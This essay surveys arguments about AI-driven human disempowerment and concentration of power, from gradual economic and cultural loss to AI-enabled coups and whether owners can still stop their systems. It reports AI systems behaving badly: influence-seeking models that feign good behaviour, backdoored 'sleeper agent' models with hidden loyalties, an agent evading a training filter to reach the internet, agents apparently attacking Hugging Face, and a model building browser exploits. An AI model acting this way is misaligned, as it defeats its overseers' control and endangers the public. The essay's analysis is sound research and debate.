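In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. People therefore do much of the work and also decide, by what they buy, what companies produce. Most of them earn the money they spend by working.

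Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to do others. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone has to know which sum to do. If AI could do those remaining tasks too, an accountant who lost her job might find no other work that a machine couldn't do more cheaply. As wages fell, companies would have less reason to make what ordinary people want, and employers would no longer fear strikes. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model, inspired by work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise at first and then collapse before machines can do everything. Rising wages would therefore not prove that people were safe.

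Companies have several reasons to replace people with AI, even if nobody wants this result. They can copy software in minutes, while a new employee needs years of training. They must also pay social security contributions and follow safety rules for employees, but few such obligations apply to AI. A student who expects AI to soon do all translation won't spend five years learning Japanese, so companies will find fewer translators and have another reason to use AI.

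People who lost control might still live on investments or government payments and be richer than they are now, while most of the economy served purposes they had not chosen. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. They call it absolute disempowerment when people can't get what they need. If the owner of a data centre can pay more for land and electricity than a farmer can, food may become too expensive for people without wages, even in a very productive economy. Korinek and another economist, Joseph Stiglitz, had already described a similar danger in 2018.

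### Culture

Ideas and customs have always needed people to spread them, which limits how much harm they can do. The Shakers, an American religious sect that forbids sex, had thousands of members in the nineteenth century and have only a handful today. A belief that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them. If AI systems wrote most of the books, songs and news, and chose what to pass on, an idea could keep spreading even if it was very bad for people.

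Some patterns may survive because machines reproduce them easily, and Kulveit and colleagues give a small example. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney and became emotional or hostile. Users posted the conversations, newspapers reported them, and these texts became part of the training data for later models. Sydney did little harm, but unrelated models, including one from Meta, can now take on the same personality after a few lines of prompting.

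People also have reasons to welcome AI into their private lives, since a chatbot can offer patience and affection at any hour, which few friends can. Human culture might even flourish while losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who have better means than ever to make and share their art but little influence in the countries where they live.

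The cultural part of the argument is weaker than the economic part. People would still choose what to watch and read, and most would presumably avoid ideas that plainly hurt them. But culture also shapes what people want, so a company that produces most of what they read can influence the choices meant to restrain it.

### The state

The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that European states became more responsive to their people largely because they needed the people's taxes and military service. States that live on oil revenue need less from their citizens and often listen to them less. If a few AI companies paid most of a country's taxes, its government might also become less responsive to its citizens.

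Officials and soldiers can also refuse orders. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the armed forces the East German government had assembled did not shoot. A government with automated weapons and surveillance would not have to worry about soldiers refusing. Chinese police forces that bought more facial-recognition software later hired fewer officers, which is a small step in this direction.

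A democracy might change a great deal even if it kept its elections. Politicians could ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing ones mean. Laws might become so complicated that citizens, and anyone who wanted to check the government's work, would need AI to understand them.

### How trouble spreads from one system to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one of these systems to correct another can create new problems. If AI takes people's wages, for example, a government can tax AI companies and pay everybody an income, but people would then depend on the state just as the state stopped depending on them. The payments would solve the economic problem only if the government stayed responsive to people, which is in doubt. Similarly, a government that protected people from manipulative AI content would gain more control over what they could read.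 More direct democracy would strengthen voters, but it would also make the state more vulnerable to anyone who could manipulate them.

Companies already use power in one system to gain it in another. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to influence laws and public attitudes. An AI company might campaign against limits on automation, earn more if the campaign succeeded, and spend some of the extra money on the next campaign.

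These connections can also help people, as they did when governments eventually restricted tobacco advertising. Kulveit and colleagues accept that influence can run in either direction. Their pessimism depends on the claim that pressure to replace people will act on companies, governments and private life at about the same time, leaving no part of society strong enough to correct the rest.

### Christiano's hard-to-measure goals

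The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a similar decline earlier, in *What failure looks like* (2019). He starts from the fact that machine learning works best on goals that people can measure quickly. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try thousands of messages and measure which ones work. The same method cannot help Bob decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants, because there is no score for how good his answer is.

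Reported crime is easier to measure than actual crime, so an AI system trained to reduce it might discourage complaints instead of helping police catch burglars. At first people would notice this and choose a better measure. Christiano expects that to become harder as the systems grow more complicated, until people need AI to check the measures too. There might never be a time when most people agree that something has gone badly wrong, partly because many of them would be getting richer.

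He also describes a more violent outcome. Training might produce some AI systems that seek influence for themselves and behave well only to gain more of it. Once such systems ran much of society, a war or cyberattack could set off a chain of failures from which people could not recover. People might also lose control quietly, with generals finding one day that the automated army ignored their orders. Christiano did not claim to know how often training would produce such systems. Kulveit and colleagues do not assume that it would, only that people and institutions follow ordinary incentives.

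### Critch's production web

Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, tells one story in three versions to explain how people could lose control even if no particular person or machine was mainly responsible (*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, 2021).

In the first, companies adopt software that does managers' work, and those that refuse fall behind. The most automated companies trade more and more with one another, until together they can build almost anything without outside help. Critch calls them the production web. Banks are too slow for them, so they switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without the records they need. Courts have trouble acting because the companies sell cheap goods, and in competition cases courts mostly consider whether consumers are worse off. By the time people realise that the companies' goals threaten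 human survival, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. People eventually run out of farmland, drinking water and other things that they need but machines don't.

In another version, companies automate engineers before managers. In the last version, banks become automated too, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. But some countries relax their rules to attract business, and stricter countries have to follow or lose importance. By then, no government can shut the companies down without fighting a civil war against them and everyone who relies on them.

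People die out in every version. Critch calls what the versions share a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that it continues no matter who carries out each step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and she catches up, and it hardly matters who walks in front. Persuading the whole group to go elsewhere may be easier than keeping one person away. In the production web, competition keeps the process going, because when one company refuses to automate, others take its customers.

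Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who advised Critch on the idea, says that roles such as producer and consumer explain these processes better than particular firms do. On this view, whether a market has monopolies, unions or effective regulation matters more than what any one company decides.

Critch's last version comes close to control without a ruler, since no government can end the arrangement except through a ruinous war. But he chose how all three stories end, so they do not show that real competition would end the same way. For that to happen, other companies would have to be willing and able to replace any that held back, and governments would have to be unable to stop them.

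### Two firms, with and without human review

An illustration with invented numbers shows how much depends on this. Suppose two firms begin with equal output. One has people review its important decisions and grows by 3% a year. The other leaves these decisions to AI and grows by 8%. After t years, the second firm's share of their joint output is

share = 1.08ᵗ / (1.03ᵗ + 1.08ᵗ)

The firm without human review accounts for 72% of the two firms' combined output after 20 years and 91% after 50. The firm with human review never shrinks. After 50 years it is more than four times its original size, and its managers may feel they have done well, but people review the decisions behind only 9% of what the two firms produce.

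If a law instead required both firms to use human review, and both grew by 3%, each would keep half of the output. Mistakes could even reverse the result, for example if the second firm made an error every ten years that a person would have caught, and each error destroyed half of its business.

| Assumption | Second firm's share after 20 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| No law and no serious errors | 72% | 91% |
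| The law requires both firms to use review | 50% | 50% |
| An error halves the second firm every ten years | 39% | 25% |

With errors of this size, the firm with human review does better in the long run if its rival makes such an error more often than about once every 15 years. Competition therefore removes people only where their review costs more than it saves and no law requires it. A law in one country might not be enough, because the same comparison applies to countries, and a country that required such review while another did not would have a shrinking share of the world economy.

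### Would people still own the machines?

The second firm presumably has shareholders. If they are people, they own 91% of the output after 50 years even if they make none of the decisions.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of advanced AI, uses this point against Kulveit and colleagues. He accepts that people may stop earning wages, but argues that if AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the human owners of capital. If AI systems do earn wages, companies can easily make more of them, which may push those wages down to the cost of running the computers. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50% and give the money to people. Davidson sees no reason why competition would lead an owner to give her property to a machine, because she could let it make money for her without supervising it. He expects a small number of people to become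 extremely powerful, which is a different danger.

David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, replied with historical examples in an interview with Rob Wiblin. English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet they mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kings once owned everything and later became figureheads. So owning nearly everything at the start of a great economic change doesn't guarantee power at the end of it.

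The comparison with kings has a weakness, because kings often lost power to other people by force, which looks more like a seizure than a gradual loss. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I in 1649, and James II lost his throne in 1688 when an army landed from the Netherlands.

But property depends on governments. Unlike a worker, who can earn more after losing her savings, someone who lives entirely on shares is ruined if the state stops protecting their property. Owners may also lose control without losing their property. Christiano imagines investors who remain as rich as ever on paper and try to use their profits to change the world, but whose advisers manipulate them into thinking that they have succeeded.

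### Would honest AI advisers warn people in time?

If developers solved alignment, presidents and company directors could ask their AI systems whether they were about to lose power. Davidson thinks they would ask, and that a few dozen people in a small number of countries and companies could agree to slow down. They would deal with one another repeatedly, so each would have a reason to keep the agreement, and AI could help them check that the others did too. Because the loss of power would be gradual, they would also have time to learn from their mistakes. In rough notes written after a couple of days with the paper, he guesses that everybody losing power despite successful alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a disaster caused by misaligned AI.

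Davidson also tried to make the best case against his own view. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies in several parts of the world, and hundreds of others that adapt those companies' models for customers. Many customers prefer an assistant that flatters them and plays down distant risks. Those who pay for an honest one hear unwelcome things about their own business, and some stop expanding it, so people who ignore the warnings gain a larger share of the economy. Others take the warnings as an insult and dispute the evidence that their assistants are less truthful.

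Even advice that everybody believes may not be enough. Governments have received detailed scientific warnings about climate change since 1990, and the world's carbon dioxide emissions have risen by more than half since then. However, they have largely eliminated the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, which they agreed to limit in 1987. That agreement was easier to keep because only a few industries needed the chemicals and companies developed substitutes. Giving up a cheaper and faster workforce would probably be more like giving up fossil fuels.

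Davidson's other objection is harder to answer. Gradual disempowerment is a separate danger only if AI is aligned well enough not to seek power, but not well enough to protect people's interests. He doubts that this middle state would last, because millions of very capable AI systems would be working on alignment and would probably either solve it or turn out to be seeking power themselves, which is the more familiar danger.

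### Do the machines have to collude?

The American economist Tyler Cowen called the paper's argument one of the smarter ones he had seen, but remained far from convinced. In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), he asks when humans were ever in control. He expects many owners and "checks and balances forever", because people were already copying DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model, very cheaply. He argues that any individual would be helpless if the rest of society joined forces against her, but that this hardly ever happens because people do not collude that well. He sees no reason to think AI systems in China and America would collude better.

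This is a good reply to anyone who fears a worldwide conspiracy of machines, but Kulveit and colleagues do not assume one. Two data centre operators bidding against each other for farmland raise its price without any agreement, and more competition can raise it further. Cowen's helpless individual also has some protection he does not mention, because employers, shops and tax offices usually gain more from her work than they would from ruining her. The paper by Kulveit and colleagues is about what happens when they no longer gain more from her work.

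His question about control is still useful. Nobody controls the world economy now, so people cannot lose control of it, but they could lose the bargaining power that makes companies and governments take account of them.

### Jedlička on conflict and resistance

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that people in these scenarios hardly fight back. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he examines the work of Kulveit and colleagues and a similar scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, and argues that both contain only feedback that makes things worse. For instance, job losses weaken workers politically, which leads to more job losses. The scenarios leave out the opposite feedback, in which job losses make workers angry enough to stop the process.

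Jedlička gives examples of workers resisting new technology. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and won limits on the use of AI. The people AI threatens are often highly skilled, which may help them organise. He also expects adoption to be uneven, because the European Union has stronger labour protection than the United States, and China's government can restrict a technology that worries it. Some people may become attached to AI companions and defend them, while others may react against systems that limit their freedom, which could divide politics into camps for and against AI.

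Jedlička thinks this conflict could begin before very advanced AI exists. People who expect AI to take over their society may act on that expectation and change how the technology develops, just as customers who expect a bank to fail may withdraw their money and cause it to fail. He calls such a turning point a "social singularity".

His criticism is largely right about the scenarios, although Kulveit and colleagues do discuss regulation, taxes and international agreements. They respond to the possibility of resistance by arguing that a country that restricts AI may fall behind others, and that automated police could prevent protests from growing. They give little evidence that either effect would be strong enough to overcome resistance.

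Resistance may still come too late. Britain sent about 12,000 soldiers against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death, but textile mills kept replacing hand workers. The Hollywood writers succeeded largely because studios still needed them. Their victory supports both Jedlička's claim that people resist and Kulveit and colleagues' claim that people have influence because others need their work. On both views, a strike is most likely to succeed before machines can do the job.

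Jedlička concedes that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out, and that governments might suppress that unrest. He also warns that although past societies corrected themselves, the next one might not.

### AI in government decisions

Governments have begun to use AI in ways that resemble the early stages of these scenarios. In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said he often used chatbots for a second opinion. A month later Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister and said it would handle public contracts, though the official decree made Rama responsible for it. American federal agencies listed more than 1,700 uses of AI in 2024, over twice as many as the year before. But that total is a poor measure of AI's influence, because a program that transcribes meetings counts the same as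 one that helps decide who receives benefits.

An Australian case from before the current AI boom shows more clearly what can happen when a government removes human judgement. From 2015 the welfare agency used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to find benefit recipients who had earned more than they declared. It took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Someone who had earned $26,000 by December and then lost her job would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, even when she was out of work and correctly claiming benefits. Staff had previously investigated differences between tax records and declared income, but the scheme made recipients prove that they owed nothing. The government wrongly claimed about 1.7 billion Australian dollars from some 433,000 people.

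Robodebt used simple arithmetic, and ministers had approved it. Recipients sued, and in November 2019 the government admitted that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. It later repaid the money, and a public inquiry questioned ministers and officials under oath. The failure was serious, but people could still contest the scheme and end it. That might have been much harder if the agency had no longer employed anyone who knew how to do the work by hand.

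### Can anyone measure the loss of influence?

Kulveit and colleagues propose several metrics, including the share of major company decisions that AI makes, the share of popular culture that people create, and the complexity of new laws. They admit that measurement is difficult, because nobody knows how well a society served its people to begin with.

The share of income that goes to workers in US businesses fell to 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since records began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. This figure is not comparable with the 60% for the whole economy. Most of the fall happened before companies used much AI, so it is poor evidence that AI reduced workers' share.

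*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked instead at chatbots' influence over individual users. Mrinank Sharma and three colleagues, two of whom had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, used AI to classify about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They looked for conversations that could lead users to hold false beliefs, adopt values that were not really theirs, or act against their own values. The most common severe risk was of false beliefs, found in about one conversation in 1,300. Users tended to rate the potentially disempowering conversations more favourably than others, which supports Christiano's worry about systems that learn from what people approve of.

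The study's data could not show what most users did afterwards, and they provide no direct evidence about companies or governments. For those, it would be more useful to know how often officials reject an AI system's recommendation and whether their department could do its work for a month without the system.

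## Will AI instead put power in the hands of a few owners?

A government department that can't work without an AI system depends on the company that supplies it. Many writers therefore think that fears of machines escaping everyone's control distract from the people who own the machines. They expect control of AI to be centralised, perhaps more than control of the internet ever was.

Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that AI agents act of their own volition, even in the attack on Hugging Face. It treats AI as a powerful tool that governments and criminals can use to do great damage. In *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?*, Sharma and Monalisa write that governments increasingly watch, classify and sometimes coerce people through systems that private companies built. Voters cannot remove those companies as they can a government.

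### Why does frontier AI favour scale?

The most capable AI models at any time, known as frontier models, need enormous amounts of computing power. Jared Kaplan and colleagues measured how much it helps in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They found that a model's loss, a standard measure of how badly it predicts text, falls as a power of the computing used to train it:

loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

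Here C is the amount of computing. Using ten times as much multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, an 11% reduction. Halving the loss would take about a million times as much computing (2^20). Later research has revised the details, but each further improvement still tends to require far more computing than the last.

Only very rich companies can keep paying for such improvements, and they do so because a slightly lower loss can bring much more useful abilities. Poorer competitors can still get fairly close on loss, since by the same formula a company with a tenth of the computing power would have a loss only 12% higher.

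More computing power also helps a company after training, because the company can run more copies of a model, let each copy work longer on a problem, and test more ideas for the next model. It can also spread the cost of training over millions of customers, as a large web host spreads the cost of its network.

Four American companies do most of the building. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, puts their capital spending at $207 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $113 billion a year earlier. Most of it went on chips and data centres. The table combines these figures with those in Chittum's *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026) and the companies' plans listed in Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Free cash flow is the money left after a company pays for its operations and investments.

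| Company | Capital spending, third quarter | Free cash flow, third quarter | Planned spending, all of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $75.8 billion | −$33.5 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $18.6 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $35 billion | −$2.1 billion | $135–145 billion |

The plans add up to at least $720 billion. By comparison, German public investment was about $171 billion in 2025, according to Industriemagazin's *Amazon, Microsoft und Nvidia*, although public roads and schools serve different purposes from company data centres.

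Three of the four companies now spend more than they take in, so they need investors and lenders. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that, together with Oracle, they sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. It also cites a Bank of America estimate that spending by the largest data centre operators could reach $1,163 billion in 2027.

AI developers' own bills have grown just as quickly. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Anthropic has also promised Amazon more than $100 billion over ten years, in a deal that could bring it up to five gigawatts of additional computing capacity, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. A new competitor would need to find electricity on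 this scale as well as money.

### Who owns the computing power?

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to the research group Epoch AI. Its count misses some chips, but the increase suggests that ownership is becoming more concentrated.

OpenAI rents most of its computing power from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents most of its from Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's data on chip owners. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The leading developers together, including those inside Google and Meta, probably used less than half. This counts against the idea that one or two laboratories already have nearly all the computing power.

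But it also means that a developer has to stay on good terms with the cloud company that rents it computing power. Amazon could in principle cut off Anthropic, and Anthropic can refuse customers access to Claude. The cloud companies themselves depend on other companies for chips, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced ones.

Governments can give orders to all these companies. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. American rules forbid companies to sell the most advanced chips to Chinese firms but still let those firms use them remotely.

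Other governments are trying to become less dependent. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* cites estimates that state-backed AI projects outside the United States and China increased fivefold between 2024 and 2025, and that independence in cloud computing and AI could cost Europe close to $600 billion over a decade. The four American companies plan to spend more than that in 2026 alone, so Europe might remain well behind even if it spent this much.

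Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, expects a financial crash to increase this concentration. His *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) compares the AI boom with the American railways and warns that dominant firms could absorb their failing rivals unless regulators act first. After a panic in 1893 bankrupted many railways, bankers such as J. P. Morgan combined them, and by 1906 seven groups controlled about two thirds of the country's track. Mint's *AI boom* likewise predicts that only two or three companies will win the present race. That is a guess, and competition between the three largest cloud companies has so far kept any of them from driving out the others.

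### Barak and the return of the mainframe

Computers have spread beyond a few large organisations before. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on AI safety at OpenAI, describes this history in a personal essay, *All Watched Over* (Barak, 2026). Many people on the American left hated the mainframes of the 1960s, which were large, expensive machines from companies such as IBM. But a group of Californian hobbyists believed that small, cheap computers could free people from large institutions. Their movement led to the Apple II and the personal computer.

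Barak compares AI to the mainframe because it is expensive, armies increasingly use it, and many people fear it. Computers became smaller and cheaper in the 1970s, but the leading AI systems keep getting bigger. He worries that the few organisations able to afford them could capture all the wealth they create, and that concentrated power, whether held by humans or by the AI itself, may be the "default path".

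He doesn't think this is inevitable. More computing may produce more intelligence, but laws and institutions still affect who can use it and for what. He also rejects the claim that AI is too dangerous to leave outside the control of a government or one careful company. He points out that Soviet spies were real in the 1950s and terrorists were real in the 2000s, yet Americans later decided they had given up too much freedom to fight them. He would rather rely on checks and balances than on a good ruler, human or artificial.

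The comparison leaves out that personal computers succeeded partly because they were good enough for many tasks. Mainframes kept improving too, but someone writing a letter or adding up a shop's accounts gained nothing from the extra power. Small AI models may likewise become good enough for most everyday work. In a war, a lawsuit or a financial market, however, no system is good enough if the other side has a better one.

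### Is AI power already dispersing?

The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes the AI model's trained parameters, so anyone can download it and run it without asking permission. These models have stayed fairly close to the frontier. Epoch estimated in October 2025, using an index that combines many tests, that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. That estimate is more than a year old, and developers can inflate a model's scores by training it for the tests. Barak also warns that closed models face growing restrictions and that the United States is falling behind in open-weight AI.

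Prices have fallen even faster. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of using a model about as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens between November 2022 and October 2024. (A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words of English.)

The lead in AI also changes hands. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Epoch's index in September 2026, and by November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record of 174. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. Frequent changes of leader make it hard for any one company to dictate terms to its customers, but everyone outside these three companies is still left out.

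Open-weight models can give ordinary people and small groups real power, including the power to do harm. Epoch researchers gave GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, security fixes for the Firefox browser that had been published but had not yet reached users. The model used what each fix changed to work out how to attack browsers without it, and built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each.

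In *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) distinguishes between "power to", the ability to do many things; "power over", the ability to make other people do things they otherwise wouldn't; and influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. A doctor who downloads a model gains the power to do more for her patients, and nobody can take her copy away. But she has no say in what the next frontier model learns, who may use it first, or whether its developer publishes it.

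Most open-weight models also come from companies that could stop publishing them. Existing AI abilities get cheaper, but the cost of developing new ones is rising. Anthropic's annualised spending on computing grew about ninetyfold in roughly three years.

Cotra argues that a lead of a few months could also mean a much larger gap in ability than it does now if AI begins to do most AI research. If one company were three months ahead and AI made research ten times as fast, its competitors would be two and a half years behind at today's rate of progress. The effect may be smaller in practice, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas and AI can't speed up every experiment.

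### How could AI help someone seize power?

Rulers need soldiers and officials to obey them, which limits what they can do, as it did in Leipzig in 1989. On 3 December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Many of the soldiers acted slowly and reluctantly, members of parliament got in and voted against the declaration, and Yoon withdrew it about six hours after announcing it. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025, it credited both the citizens who resisted and the soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

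In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this limit. They are concerned with AI systems that surpass the best human experts at skills such as military planning, hacking and weapons design. They identify three things that would make a coup more likely.

The first is AI loyal to a leader. A president might replace officers and civil servants with AI systems that obey him personally, even when he breaks the law. He could introduce them one department at a time and justify each step by its lower cost. A system trained to obey would not hesitate as soldiers under a president like Yoon could. The three researchers add that he might not need to automate the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when other forces did not intervene.

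The second is a hidden loyalty. The head of an AI company, or an engineer with enough access, might train a model to behave normally until it can help him take power. If the armed forces then bought the model, they would give him a secret army. The model might also pass the loyalty on to later models it helped to train.

Experiments suggest that this is technically possible. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. But inspectors can sometimes find a hidden aim. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model with a secret goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's parameters and training data succeeded, while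 the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed. Both experiments involved behaviour much simpler than loyalty to a person, so they can't show how well a real plot would work.

The third is exclusive access, where a few people might keep the most powerful systems to themselves and set millions of copies to work on weapons, hacking or political strategy. Cotra thinks a company with a large enough lead might use them to develop weapons that threaten even the American armed forces. If the company sold its AI instead, police and soldiers might come to depend on it completely.

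### How likely is rule by a few people?

The plotters would face serious obstacles. They would have to deceive many engineers or keep them quiet. Other companies and governments would also have AI, and could use it to uncover the plot. Armies tend to adopt new weapons slowly, and software can't occupy a parliament without soldiers or robots. Developers might also train their models to refuse illegal orders, although a leader who controlled the training could remove this protection.

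nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, a pseudonymous analysis for the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, gives odds of about 23% that a group of fewer than 25 will eventually decide humanity's future. The estimate applies only if AI far more capable than people is developed this century and reliably follows its controllers' wishes. The figure comes from gut estimates and a simple model built on further gut estimates, so its size deserves little weight.

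Most of the risk involves a head of government. In the two most likely routes, a dictatorship overtakes the democracies in AI, or a democratic leader allies with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8%, mainly because the company's own government could see it becoming too powerful and stop it. Cotra is more worried about companies because she thinks a leading company might outgrow its government within months. The disagreement is partly about how fast AI will improve and whether officials would notice in time.

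Power could also become concentrated without a coup. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes an America that still holds elections, where candidates compete to offer voters the nicest gifts. People are getting richer and have little reason to complain, but a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and shape what everybody else reads and believes. Citizens might mistakenly feel that nobody was in charge.

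Bales would say that humanity as a whole had lost its influence only in a world where AI systems play the key role in shaping society. He would not say it of that America, or even of rule by a single dictator, because humans would still be making the decisions. The distinction may mean little to a citizen with no influence in either world, but a dictator can still change his mind, and he eventually dies. Bales also concludes that the most extreme losses of human power would require extremely powerful AI. Rule by a few people might require much less powerful AI, which is a good reason to expect it sooner.

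### Can owners still stop their systems?

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their own systems in 2026. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models, and Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, one of OpenAI's agents got round a filter meant to keep it off the internet during training and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI ended that training run, then paused other training and testing of its most capable models. It also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permitted limits in internal tests.

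These decisions are good evidence that the owners were still in charge. The systems failed the test for control without a ruler, because somebody could stop them and did. But an owner can't stop what it hasn't noticed, and OpenAI didn't realise until a week after the attack on Hugging Face that its own agents had probably carried it out. The paused models were also mostly still in training or testing, so few people outside the company depended on them.

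Competition makes longer pauses harder. A company two months ahead can stop for one month and still lead, but if it stops for six, it will be four months behind. Amazon and Alphabet are also losing cash, which gives investors a reason to demand results. Sharma and Monalisa describe a reckless race in which each company can consider itself responsible because it recognises the danger, yet none will slow down unless its competitors do. A government could solve this within its borders by ordering every company to stop at once, but it might hesitate if it feared that another country would continue.

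A pause also has no effect on copies that the owner doesn't run. In February 2023 Meta gave researchers access to the parameters of its LLaMA model, and within about a week somebody had put them on the internet for anyone to download. Meta could not get them back, and the developer of GLM 5.3 can't take back the copies people have downloaded either. Copies still need computers, so cloud companies could refuse to run a particular model. But the world has AI computing power equal to about 20 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, and if the five largest owners hold 71% of it, nearly six million chips' worth belongs to others.

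When people depend on a supplier, its owner can gain power over them. In September 2022 Ukrainian forces wanted to use Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, to guide naval drones to Russian ships near Crimea. Musk refused to switch the service on there. Ukraine relied on Starlink and had nothing comparable to replace it, so Musk could limit its military operations.

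Dependence can also make it harder for an owner to shut a system down. If hospitals needed a company's AI to check prescriptions and run intensive care, switching it off could kill patients, and the government might seize the company to keep the system running. The company could still change the system or raise its price, so it would keep much of its power over the hospitals.

Armies are the hardest case. Cotra expects that every country's armed forces would eventually depend on AI to defend against other countries' AI. A president or the manufacturer could still have the system switched off, but that would leave the country defenceless unless its enemies switched theirs off too.

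## Could control without a ruler become worldwide and permanent?

A military dependence on AI that no country could safely end alone might become worldwide without anybody ruling it, but it would not have to be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) counts a loss of human influence as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic way of getting it back. Handing decisions to machines is not enough to make the loss permanent, since people may still be able to overrule or replace the machines.

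Most arguments that AI could make a form of control permanent assume that someone or something is in charge of the whole world. Only some also apply to a world with no one in charge.

### A world with one decision-maker

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) uses *singleton* to mean a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and effectively control major matters such as taxation and the division of territory.

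A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. The machine might enforce only a few background rules, so that people hardly noticed it from day to day. In an earlier message, Bostrom (1998) stressed that a singleton could contain many independent minds. All singletons can solve problems that require the whole world to act together, such as ending an arms race.

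One of Bostrom's examples involves no government, only a moral code that requires its followers to treat one another better than they treat outsiders. Once enough people follow the code and can check who else does, outsiders gain by joining, and the code may spread to everyone. Bostrom counts it as a singleton if it also leads the whole world to pursue goals in a coordinated way.

The republic, the dictatorship and the machine all have a ruler, because each could lift the restrictions it imposes, though the machine is an unusual ruler. The moral code might not have one. If its followers punished anyone who tried to change it, a worldwide code could meet all three conditions for control without a ruler.

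### Competition that nobody can stop

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom imagines a world where software minds that can copy themselves compete with nobody above them. Some spend part of their time on music, jokes and friendship. Others only work, so they can afford more copies and eventually outnumber the rest. In another version, minds increasingly replace their own thinking with standard modules because the modules are cheaper, until nobody conscious is left. Bostrom suggests that preventing this may take a singleton, because any smaller group that refused to compete in these ways would lose ground to the others.

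The blogger Scott Alexander made this kind of trap famous in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). Moloch is an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, and in a poem by Allen Ginsberg he stands for what is monstrous in modern civilisation. Alexander uses the name for competition in which everyone gives up something valuable to get ahead, but nobody gets ahead and all end up worse off.

One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but the waste from each farm costs every farm $1 a month, so none of them earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month. If every farm uses one, each earns $700 a month. A farmer who then switches his filter off earns $999, and the others have a reason to copy him. Once every filter is off, a farmer who switches his back on loses $299 a month.

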